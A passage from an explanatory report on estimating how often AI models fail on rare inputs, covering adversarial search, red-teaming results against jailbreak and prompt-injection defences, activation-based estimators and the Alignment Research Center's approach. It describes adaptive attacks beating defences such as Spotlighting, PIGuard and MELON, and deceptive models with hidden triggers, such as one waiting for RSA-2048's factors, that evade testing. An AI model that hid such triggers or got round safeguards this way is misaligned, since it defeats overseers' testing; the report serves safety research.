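| Pernice and Aranguri | The answer to one prompt | Comply with a harmful request |
| Jones and colleagues | The prompts, and in one measure the answers | Reach a high p(x) or give a harmful answer |

Even perfect estimates of p(x) may not be enough to estimate the overall failure probability. In the earlier example, only one request in 10,000 could produce a failure. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the average of its 1,000 perfect estimates is zero.

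Finding those requests takes a proposal over prompts as well as one over answers. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with methods like Wu and Hilton's, but did not try it. Each sample's weight would be the product of a prompt weight and an answer weight. If each proposal worked as well as the shifted Gaussian did at t = 5, about 4,400 samples would be enough to estimate a joint probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to within 10%. If either proposal missed the main failure region, the estimate would most likely be too low or zero.

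## What does adversarial search show, and what does a failed search mean?

An importance sampler has to produce failures and estimate how common they are. *Adversarial search* only has to produce failures, so it looks for any input that triggers the target event. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that carries out such a search.

Most searches run in a loop. They propose inputs, score how close each comes to causing a failure, and use the best to propose more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) run this loop using the model's gradients, a language model trained to write attacks, a genetic algorithm, and human volunteers. These methods don't have to draw their inputs from D, so their success rate is not the probability of failure under D.

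### What does a found input prove?

Anyone can confirm a found failure by running the model on the input, so people can only dispute whether the output counts as one. In June 2026, for example, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A formal test C, fixed in advance, would determine whether an output counts.

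In the earlier example of a 30-token input whose tokens each have probability 1 in 1,000, the lower bound was only 10⁻⁹⁰, and finding a million such inputs would raise it only to 10⁻⁸⁴. Finding out which tokens matter helps much more. Suppose a tester keeps three of the tokens, redraws the other 27 from D 1,000 times, and sees 500 failures. At 99% confidence, the model fails on at least 46% of the inputs that have those three tokens in those positions. Such inputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁹, so the lower bound rises by about 80 orders of magnitude, to 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

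### What does a failed search rule out?

When a search finds no failures, only its random samples give an upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose a search draws 1,000 inputs from D, tries 499 edits of each, and finds no failures. The 1,000 starting inputs give an upper limit of 0.3% at 95% confidence. The edits do not lower this limit because they are not draws from D. If all 500,000 inputs had been independent draws from D, the limit would be 6 × 10⁻⁶.

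A failed search can still lower the probability that a failure exists, and it lowers it more when the search is better at finding failures. Nasr and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how often a search finds them. On a selected set of test scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed 31% of the failures that people could find. If a new model had a 50% chance of having such a failure, and the same miss rate applied, a failed search would lower that chance to 24%. For failures that people also miss, the search's miss rate is unknown and could be close to 100%.

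What a failed search means also depends on how extensive the search was. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that rank documents or score answers, testing 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps. They found that smaller search budgets can make a model look more robust than it is.

### How often do stronger searches overturn robustness claims?

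Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the stronger searches by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. They let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. PIGuard, a classifier that screens inputs, did somewhat better, and the search beat it 71% of the time. MELON reruns the model with a different request to check whether it takes the same actions.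 The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

These results show that a near-zero success rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. They don't show that 90% of all robustness claims are false, because the 12 defences are not a random sample and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each.

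*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But newer systems are harder to break. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times more expert effort on the more resistant of two models released six months apart.

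By mid-2026, some searches of the strongest models were failing. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, built by automatically combining known techniques, against four models. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. Finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost an attacker more than $14,000.

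FAR.AI calls this "not a certificate of safety", and attackers with more expertise found many more jailbreaks for some of the models. A model that complied with 70% of harmful requests under some attack could also still count as having no universal jailbreak, because of how the term is defined. Knowing the resources an attack requires is useful for assessing deliberate misuse, but they can't be converted into a probability under D.

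The type of search still matters for these models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on each apparent success. It found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and that most of the models' remaining failures came from attacks that adapted over several attempts.

### Does training on found failures fix the problem?

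Developers can immediately train a model on the failures a search finds, which they can't do with an estimate or a bound such as 1/26. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection in this way.

But the training may protect only against attacks like the ones in the training data. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on such training. One of them, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of those from an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training helps meaningfully only when it keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

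Go is a good test of that approach because the rules are simple and the programs are far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied KataGo, a leading Go program that loses to a strange strategy in which the opponent captures a large ring-shaped group of its stones. After training on examples of this strategy, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

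They also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A freshly trained attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It did so with another version of the ring strategy, which amateur players easily learn to avoid. (This attacker did worse when the defender spent longer searching for each move.)

Training against one attack also helps against similar attacks. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a spam filter trained on messages with inserted characters was at most 2.3 percentage points behind a fully trained filter on five related attacks, but 19.8 points behind on attacks that swap letters for lookalike characters. *destroR* (2025) is more positive and finds that training Bangla-language classifiers on one attack also made others less successful, but it does not yet have matching results for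 classifiers without that training, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Tamber and colleagues got the best protection by combining several types of training. The combination could beat a single type even on the attack that type was designed for.

### Can a failure be impossible to find but easy to estimate?

Some search could find each of the failures above, but searching is impractical for the earlier model that outputs a SHA-256 hash. If the target event is that the hash starts with 100 zero bits, finding one such input would take about 10³⁰ attempts. We can still estimate the event's probability by treating the bits as fair coin flips, which gives 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

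A moment bound would be far higher than this estimate. If someone could prove that the number of zeros among the 100 bits has mean 50 and variance 25, as it would for fair coins, the event would be ten standard deviations from the mean. Cantelli's inequality would then give an upper bound of 1/101 on its probability.

The Alignment Research Center makes a similar argument using a hypothetical model that fails whenever its input, read as a list of true and false values, satisfies every clause of a 3-SAT formula. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of their eight combinations, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a random input would satisfy a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. For one formula with three clauses and five variables, this estimate is 67%, while the exact probability is 62.5% (20/32). For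 4,200 clauses, the estimate is about 10⁻²⁴⁴ and is no harder to calculate, but no known algorithm can efficiently find a satisfying input for every formula of that size.

The estimate (7/8)^C is exactly right on average over randomly generated formulas, but it can be badly wrong for a particular one. The same is true in another of the Center's examples, where a function is equally likely to fail on none of its N inputs or on exactly one. If nobody can tell which, 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate of the failure probability, although the true value is either 0 or 1/N.

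This argument is weaker for trained models because training does not pick a network at random. The Center accepts that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate. For example, if training had selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, (7/8)^C would be far too low. The Center hopes to build an estimator that learns whatever information training used to select the model. Hilton explains that the Center's recent theoretical work is on networks with random weights. Trained networks are much harder, he says, because an estimator must find all of their structure, and someone may first have to point out a backdoor. The hash and the formula show that a probability can be easy to estimate even when a search fails, but they don't show that any method could estimate the probability of a trigger hidden in a trained network.

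Even a good estimate may not help with the worst triggers. The Center suggests that a deceptive AI system could wait for the answer to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve eventually. Suppose it waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A red team cannot produce them, and random guessing would succeed with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. An estimate that small would be correct and look reassuring, but the harmful behavior could still be triggered once someone published the factors.

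### Treating a red team as a distribution

A red team's procedure has some probability of producing a failure even if it has never done so. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes treating the procedure as the input distribution D and asking how likely it is to produce a failure.

If a team runs its whole search procedure 100 times, independently and on the same model, and never succeeds, the chance that a run succeeds is at most 3% at 95% confidence. This limit does not apply to any other procedure, such as the one a real attacker uses.

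An estimator might detect much rarer failures. In Hilton's example of the model that waits for 2032, three neurons might each check one of the newspaper details that the testers randomise. If each neuron fires on one draw in 1,000, all three may never fire together during testing. An estimator that found the three neurons and treated them as independent would put the probability of failure at 10⁻⁹. Hilton adds that the distribution could even be one that nobody can sample from, such as inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros.

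The online comment *Discussing the application of heuristic estimators to adversarial training* describes how to train a model using estimates of its probability of catastrophe. Training alternates between finding a distribution of inputs on which the estimate is high and adjusting the model to lower the logarithm of the estimate. The distribution can be a language model that is first prompted to write test cases, then trained to write ones that raise the estimate. The aim is a failure rate far below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, which ordinary training on found failures cannot reliably achieve.

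However, this training lowers the *estimate*, and the model may end up with kinds of failure that the estimator overlooks. A certified bound with exact moments would not have this problem, because lowering it lowers the highest possible failure rate. But a skilled red team moves the margin closer to the threshold, which makes the bound looser. If the red team's inputs have an average margin of −4 instead of −10, with the same standard deviation of 2, then t = 2 and Cantelli's bound is 20%. Fourteen independent failed attempts would also limit the failure rate to 20% at 95% confidence.

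### When is a failed search a proof?

A search that covers every input in a set and finds no failure proves that the set contains none. Unlike a bound under a single distribution D, this result holds for every distribution over the set, including one chosen by an attacker.

Checking every prompt is practical only for small sets. If a prompt has fixed wording and two blanks, each of which can be any of the benchmark's tokens, checking every version takes fewer runs than Wu and Hilton made for each model and distribution. With a third blank, it would take about 26,000 times as many runs as they made. The model must also be deterministic, because running a prompt once does not cover every answer that a model could sample.

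Checking part of the input space can give an upper bound, as in branch and bound. Suppose a customer-service model receives one of 10,000 standard questions 99.9% of the time, and a developer confirms that it answers all of them safely. The failure probability under that distribution is then at most 0.1%. Free text has no such small set of common inputs to check.

It can be easier to restrict what the model can do. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses exhaustive enumeration to support a narrow guarantee that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. An adaptive attacker also failed in all 12 attempts to break this guarantee. Without the enumeration, those failures would be weak evidence, since even 12 failures in independent random trials would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. The paper has no proof for the broader goal of ignoring injected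 instructions, but in its tests the defence blocked 94% of a fixed set of attacks.

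## What do estimates gain by giving up the guarantee?

Suppose a search finds no failing input and the best certified bound is still 1/26. A developer can get a far lower number from the same mean and variance by assuming a shape for the margin's tail. If the margin is Gaussian with t = 5, it is positive with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. This is only an estimate, because the mean and variance alone still allow a true probability as high as 1/26. Wu and Hilton call the approach *activation extrapolation*. It fits a distribution to the activations or logits of ordinary inputs and uses the tail to estimate the rare probability. It needs no failing inputs, so it can give a nonzero estimate even when importance sampling finds none.

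### A Gaussian fit to the margin

The simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference. Wu and Hilton run 65,536 inputs, subtract the highest logit from the target's logit on each one, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the differences. They count the target among the competitors, so the difference is zero when the target wins and never positive. For tokens this rare, that is nearly the same as the logit margin. The estimate is

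exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c.

With a = 1/√2 and the other constants at zero, the expression becomes exp(−t²/2), which has the shape of the Gaussian density and roughly follows the Gaussian tail. Wu and Hilton choose the four constants for each input distribution using the true probabilities of other target tokens.

Even with this help, the method barely beats the best constant guess. Its average Itakura–Saito losses were 2.36, 2.50 and 2.48 on the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models, compared with 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 for the constant. On the 4-layer model, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 12, compared with 14 for a constant guess. It did worse than the constant in two of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. So the standardised distance is a poor guide to which tokens are rarer among those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

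### Pairing activations from different inputs

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole activation vector and makes a weaker assumption about its shape. It has four steps:

1. Run 65,536 inputs, record the 512 final activations for each, and whiten them.
2. Find the direction of the shortest whitened vector for which the target wins.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
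4. Combine every *a* with every *b*, including those from different inputs, and report the fraction of combinations in which the target wins.

This turns n = 65,536 inputs into n², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activation vectors, as many as the real inputs that Wu and Hilton ran to find the true probabilities. The region where the target wins is convex, so for a given *b* the winning values of *a* form a single interval. A computer can use a sorted list to count how many values fall inside it, without checking each combination. The same 65,536 runs can be reused for every target token.

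Suppose *a* and *b* are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the target wins when a + b > 5√2. This event has t = 5, so ordinary sampling needs about 3.5 million inputs to see it once. Pairing only needs some inputs with a large *a* and others with a large *b*, which takes around 1/√p inputs, or about 1,900. If the event depended on *a* alone, pairing wouldn't help, because no combination contains a larger *a* than the sample does. Pairing needs both parts to matter, which explains the choice of direction. The remainder *b* has 511 dimensions, so *a* would hardly matter along most directions.

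Step 4 is the weak point. Whitening makes *a* and *b* uncorrelated, but the pairing treats them as independent. Suppose the target wins when both exceed 3, and each does so on one input in 1,000. If they were independent, the target would win on one input in a million. The true probability is zero if they never exceed 3 on the same input, and one in 1,000 if they always do so together. Both cases are possible with zero correlation, because the rest of the distribution can offset the effect of these inputs on the correlation.

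QLD's average losses were 1.70, 2.09 and 2.16, better than the Gaussian fit but worse than both importance samplers on all three models. It had the lowest loss of any method in only one of the 24 combinations, Spanish tokens with the 1-layer model. On the 4-layer model the plain Gaussian fit beat it for hexadecimal strings, pieces of Python names and pattern completion. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off above the importance samplers' losses. They conclude that the independence assumption is what limits it, because more samples would have removed the error from an uneven split between *a* and *b*. (The published losses are slightly unfair to QLD. Parulekar and Liu later fixed a bug in the public code for step 2, and its results improved.)

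### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu replace the pairing with splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, works on activation vectors instead of text:

1. Run 65,536 inputs and whiten the activations, this time taken before the last LayerNorm.
2. Assume that each of the 512 whitened activations independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This assumed distribution is the *prior*.
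3. Apply splitting to 2,000 of the recorded vectors, keeping the 40% with the highest logit margins in each round.
4. In each round, move every copy 900 times. Each proposed move combines a drift towards activations that are more probable under the prior with random noise, and the sampler rejects any move that takes the margin below the current threshold.

Estimating a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 17 rounds. The "gradient" in the name is the gradient of the prior, so only the rising threshold pushes the vectors towards the target. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD, and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers.

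Even a perfect run gives only the probability of the event under the prior, but real activations may follow a different distribution. The sampler can also reach activation vectors that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their prior still treats the whitened activations as independent. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs, they used a prior that lets all the activations become large together. The share of estimates at least a thousand times too low fell from 8% to zero, which is encouraging, but the test covered only 12 tokens, so the 8% was a single token.

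Repeating the calculation does not reveal an error in the prior. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, while the error varied between tokens by roughly 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The random moves also seemed to mix well, since the margins were no longer noticeably correlated with earlier values after about 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 in each round. A developer who checked only these diagnostics would see no sign of a problem even if the estimate were a thousand times too low.

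### Why do the rankings reverse?

Parulekar and Liu propose a score that, unlike the Itakura–Saito loss, stays finite when the estimate is zero. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (x − p)(x + ε)^(−α) dx, with x running from p to q.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are equal, apart from a small effect of ε. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is *proper* for every α, meaning that an estimate equal to the true probability gets the lowest loss.

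The first four rows below use ε = 0, and the last uses the values of ε from Parulekar and Liu's main comparison.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁶ | 1,065 | 3.0 million |

Parulekar and Liu then scored the raw estimates on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Each cell gives the average loss for the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models. For comparison, the "Calibrated" column repeats the Itakura–Saito losses that Wu and Hilton reported.

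| Method | Calibrated | Raw, α = 1.5 | Raw, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.70 / 2.09 / 2.16 | 67 / 54 / 47 | 7.9 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Activation splitting | – | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |
| Gradient importance sampler | 1.37 / 1.70 / 1.92 | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Random-walk importance sampler | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.48 | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

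When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally (α = 1.5), activation splitting wins clearly on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the third. When underestimates are penalised more (α = 2), QLD wins on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while activation splitting's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more. Suppose one method is always 300 times too high, and another is exactly right for nine tokens in ten and 1,000 times too low for the tenth. At α = 1.5 their losses are 31 and 5.9, so the second method wins. At α = 2 their losses are 4.7 and 99, so the first wins.

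All of these errors are large. The best average at α = 1.5 is 17, the score an estimate about 110 times too high would get. Activation splitting's lead also depends partly on tokens whose true probabilities are uncertain. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 hits in the reference sample, activation splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, although it still did when they gave the rarest events extra weight.

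For a catastrophic-risk audit, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6, which favours methods that err on the high side. But a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. At α = 2, the loss from an overestimate on this benchmark is at most about 20. QLD's average loss for hexadecimal strings with the 2-layer model was 14,600, so at least one of its estimates there must have been more than 14,000 times too low. A developer could also guard against underestimates by multiplying any non-zero estimate by 100, but there would be no proof that this is enough either.

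The importance samplers won in the earlier study and lose badly here because the two studies treat the samplers' many zero estimates differently. Wu and Hilton's calibration replaces each output x with axᶜ + b, using known probabilities to choose a, b and c, so every zero becomes b. If a sampler returns zero mainly for the rarest tokens, b can be a reasonable guess for their probabilities, but choosing it requires knowing the usual probability of tokens that produce zeros. Without that information, the estimate remains zero, and the size of its penalty depends on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the samplers' losses changed a lot, but the comparison between QLD and activation splitting was mostly stable.

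### Cumulant propagation

All the methods so far start by running the model on sampled inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that instead estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the benchmark.) The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. An MLP alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, such as a ReLU, to each number.

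To do this, it tracks *cumulants*, which are combinations of moments. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a single variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the third cumulant is the third moment and the fourth is the kurtosis minus 3. A Gaussian has no cumulants above the second order, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The calculation proceeds layer by layer:

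1. **Input.** The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so all the variances are 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. **Weights.** Multiplying by a matrix changes the cumulants in a way that can be calculated exactly. If two independent activations each have a third cumulant of 0.3, the first minus twice the second has 0.3 − 8 × 0.3 = −2.1.
3. **ReLU.** The algorithm approximates the ReLU with a sum of Hermite polynomials, the same family that gave the bounds for Gaussian moments. It drops the high-order terms and computes the new cumulants from the old ones.
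4. **Output.** It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The first cumulant of the output is the estimate.

Width makes the dropped terms small. After a ReLU, a standard Gaussian has mean 0.40, variance 0.34 and a standardised third moment of 1.64, so it is strongly lopsided. The sum of 100 independent copies has a standardised third moment of only 0.16. Neurons in a real layer are not independent, but in a wide random network the covariance between two different neurons is usually small. Terms that relate a neuron to itself do not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues calculate them more carefully. Without this and a related correction for odd orders, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider.

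If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, the algorithm matches sampling's accuracy with about n times less computation. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and averages over the random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any one network. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

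To test their algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the threshold layer, and tracked cumulants up to order 3. This took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples, and with that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, about 2 × 10⁻⁶, the algorithm's relative error was still under 30%. It beat every baseline down to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Below that its estimates were not useful, so it would not help with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ at this compute budget.

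This is by far the most accurate of these estimates, but it works because the networks are random. Training selects weights that work together, and the calculation has no good guarantee for such weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimate as a training signal to make a network of width 8 imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network stopped being random as it learned. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

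### The case for best guesses

The Alignment Research Center prefers such estimates to proofs because accurate answers are generally unattainable, and it thinks less accurate ones may be enough. A capable system would rarely take a complex catastrophic action by accident. A deceptive model would take one deliberately under some conditions, so its rate of such actions should be much higher than a benign model's. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still distinguish the two.

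Structure can also reduce the computation needed to estimate a tiny probability, as with the three neurons that each check one detail of a newspaper. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent properties, each with probability one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the catastrophe's probability as 10⁻¹⁸, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

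Finding more structure can greatly change such an estimate. For the 3-SAT formulas in the earlier discussion of search, treating the clauses as independent gave (7/8)^C, which is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ with 100 variables and 400 clauses. If none of the clauses contains a "not", however, an assignment with many true variables satisfies most of them, so the clauses are not independent. The Alignment Research Center suggests doing the calculation separately for each possible number of true variables and averaging the results. This one observation about the formula raises the estimate by 15 orders of magnitude, to about 8 × 10⁻⁹. The example supports the Center's view that an estimator must learn how training selected a network. It also shows how wrong an estimate can be before anyone notices the relevant structure.

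The Center describes two flaws in methods that model one layer at a time, as cumulant propagation does. One is that they don't keep information about how the network computed a value. Suppose a first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and a second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but if h is too complicated to model, the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability of agreement.

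The other flaw arises even if a method models all the layers together. If the method allows only activations that some real input produces, its estimate is the exact failure rate for some distribution of inputs. The estimate can then be above zero only if a failing input exists, which may be infeasible to determine. If the method also allows activations that no input produces, a network that checks its own activations for consistency could make the estimate meaningless.

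The Center's tentative answer is to keep only high-level properties, such as moments, and accept that there may be no real distribution with those properties. In a footnote, it gives the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example of how this might work. For example, suppose three coins each count as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the average product of each pair is −1/2, so that each pair differs 75% of the time. The matrix of these averages has no negative eigenvalues, so it passes the semidefinite test. But no three coins can behave this way, because at least two of them always match, so on average at most two-thirds of the pairs can differ.

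Such impossible moments don't invalidate a certified bound, because allowing extra possibilities can only raise the maximum. A program that maximizes how often the coins differ returns 75% instead of 67%, which is loose but valid. But an estimate that uses impossible moments as its best guess may be too high or too low. Cumulant propagation already carries this risk when it tracks the third order and treats higher orders as zero, because a distribution with only finitely many non-zero cumulants must be Gaussian or constant, as Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939.

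The Center's 2025 post replaces the search for a general theory with a more concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that an algorithm can use to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling in the same time. The algorithm must be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it works from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network always outputs 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. For inputs of n bits, the Center would want the algorithm to answer 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input. A mechanistic estimate based on a poor explanation could therefore be close to zero for a model that fails constantly.

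Matching the accuracy of sampling is also a low standard for rare events. When the probability is below 1/N, always estimating zero gives a smaller squared error than estimating from N samples. The Center expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. Estimating the risk of catastrophes depends on this improvement, which so far is only hoped for.

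### Matolcsi's objections

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who used to work there. Matolcsi's biggest worry is that the estimates may not work at all. He calls Wu and Hilton's study a negative result for the Center's approach, since QLD performed worse than importance sampling. He argues that a useful method would have to answer questions such as how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random dictionary words, to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he sees no hope of adding up their probabilities.

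The later results of Wu and colleagues partly answer him, because their method beats sampling on rare events, though only in random networks. A reply in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* calls purely computational systems "a clean subproblem", where nobody can blame a failure on unexplained patterns in real-world data. The Alignment Research Center is also trying to improve the methods for random networks through a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Neither Wu and colleagues' results nor the reply shows that the methods would work on ChatGPT.

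Matolcsi also objects that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three occurring together would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and that correlation comes from the people who write them. The Center answers that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi finds this reasonable for catching a scheming model, but not for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model probably contains no information about how often prompts will trigger it.

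He also says that after a year at the Center he still could not explain what "knows" means here. If it means the probability that a scheming model explicitly assigns to having a chance to act, he thinks that the task is to extract that belief from the model and that passing distributions through its layers would not help.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimate only as a quantity to minimize during training, with much simpler tools than the Center has in mind. Even then, someone has to describe realistic input distributions on which the model might fail, without being able to name a single failing input. The estimate must also be reliable enough that lowering it through training lowers the real risk. And if a model fails only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the estimated probability is so small that the training signal would be indistinguishable from noise. According to Matolcsi,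 the Center accepts this last point and believes that more sophisticated versions of the method could deal with it, but he knows of no concrete proposal.

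## What would each method report about the same hidden failure?

Most of these methods can miss a trigger even when it is far more common than the factors of RSA-2048. Suppose D picks each of five particular tokens, in fixed positions, independently with probability 1/10, so all five appear together on one input in 100,000. On those inputs the standardised margin X is 5, just enough for the target event to happen. On all other inputs X follows a standard Gaussian, and any four of the tokens without the fifth have no effect on the model.

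The trigger causes failures with probability 10⁻⁵ and the Gaussian tail adds 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the true failure probability is 1.03 × 10⁻⁵. At a million queries a day, the model fails about ten times a day, and the trigger causes 97% of those failures.

### Does the trigger show up in the moments?

The trigger changes the average square and the average fourth power of X as follows:

E[X²] = (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 1 + 10⁻⁵ × 25 = 1.00024

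E[X⁴] = (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 3 + 10⁻⁵ × 625 = 3.0062

The table compares these shifts with the typical error of an average over 65,536 inputs.

| Average of | Without the trigger | Shift from the trigger | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0039 |
| X² | 1 | 0.00024 | 0.0055 |
| X⁴ | 3 | 0.0062 | 0.038 |
| X¹⁰ | 945 | 98 | 100 |

The shift in the fourth moment is about a sixth of its standard error. The shift would reach twice the standard error with about 10 million inputs, and around 100 of those would be triggered. Simply checking for positive margins would have revealed the problem with far fewer inputs.

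A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 52% chance of containing no triggered input. In that case, the data come from an exact Gaussian, so no statistic computed from them can reveal the trigger. If one triggered input appears, it raises the sample's fourth moment by 0.0095, a quarter of the standard error, but its positive margin is easy to see.

### What answer does each method give?

Suppose the sample contains no failures, and the importance sampler and the search both follow gradients that do not lead to the trigger.

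| Method | Answer | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the mean and variance | 3.8% | 3,700 times higher |
| Bound with a kurtosis of at most 3 | 0.35% | 340 times higher |
| Counting, at 95% confidence | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 times higher |
| Bound for a sub-Gaussian tail with scale 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 times too low |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 times too low |
| Importance sampling | about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 times too low |
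| Adversarial search | at best, an input that fails without the trigger | no probability |

The two-moment bound holds, and counting gives a much lower limit, as expected from the earlier comparison with clean samples. The kurtosis bound assumes a kurtosis that is slightly too low, because the trigger raises it to 3.005. Correcting this only changes the bound from 1/289 to 1/288.

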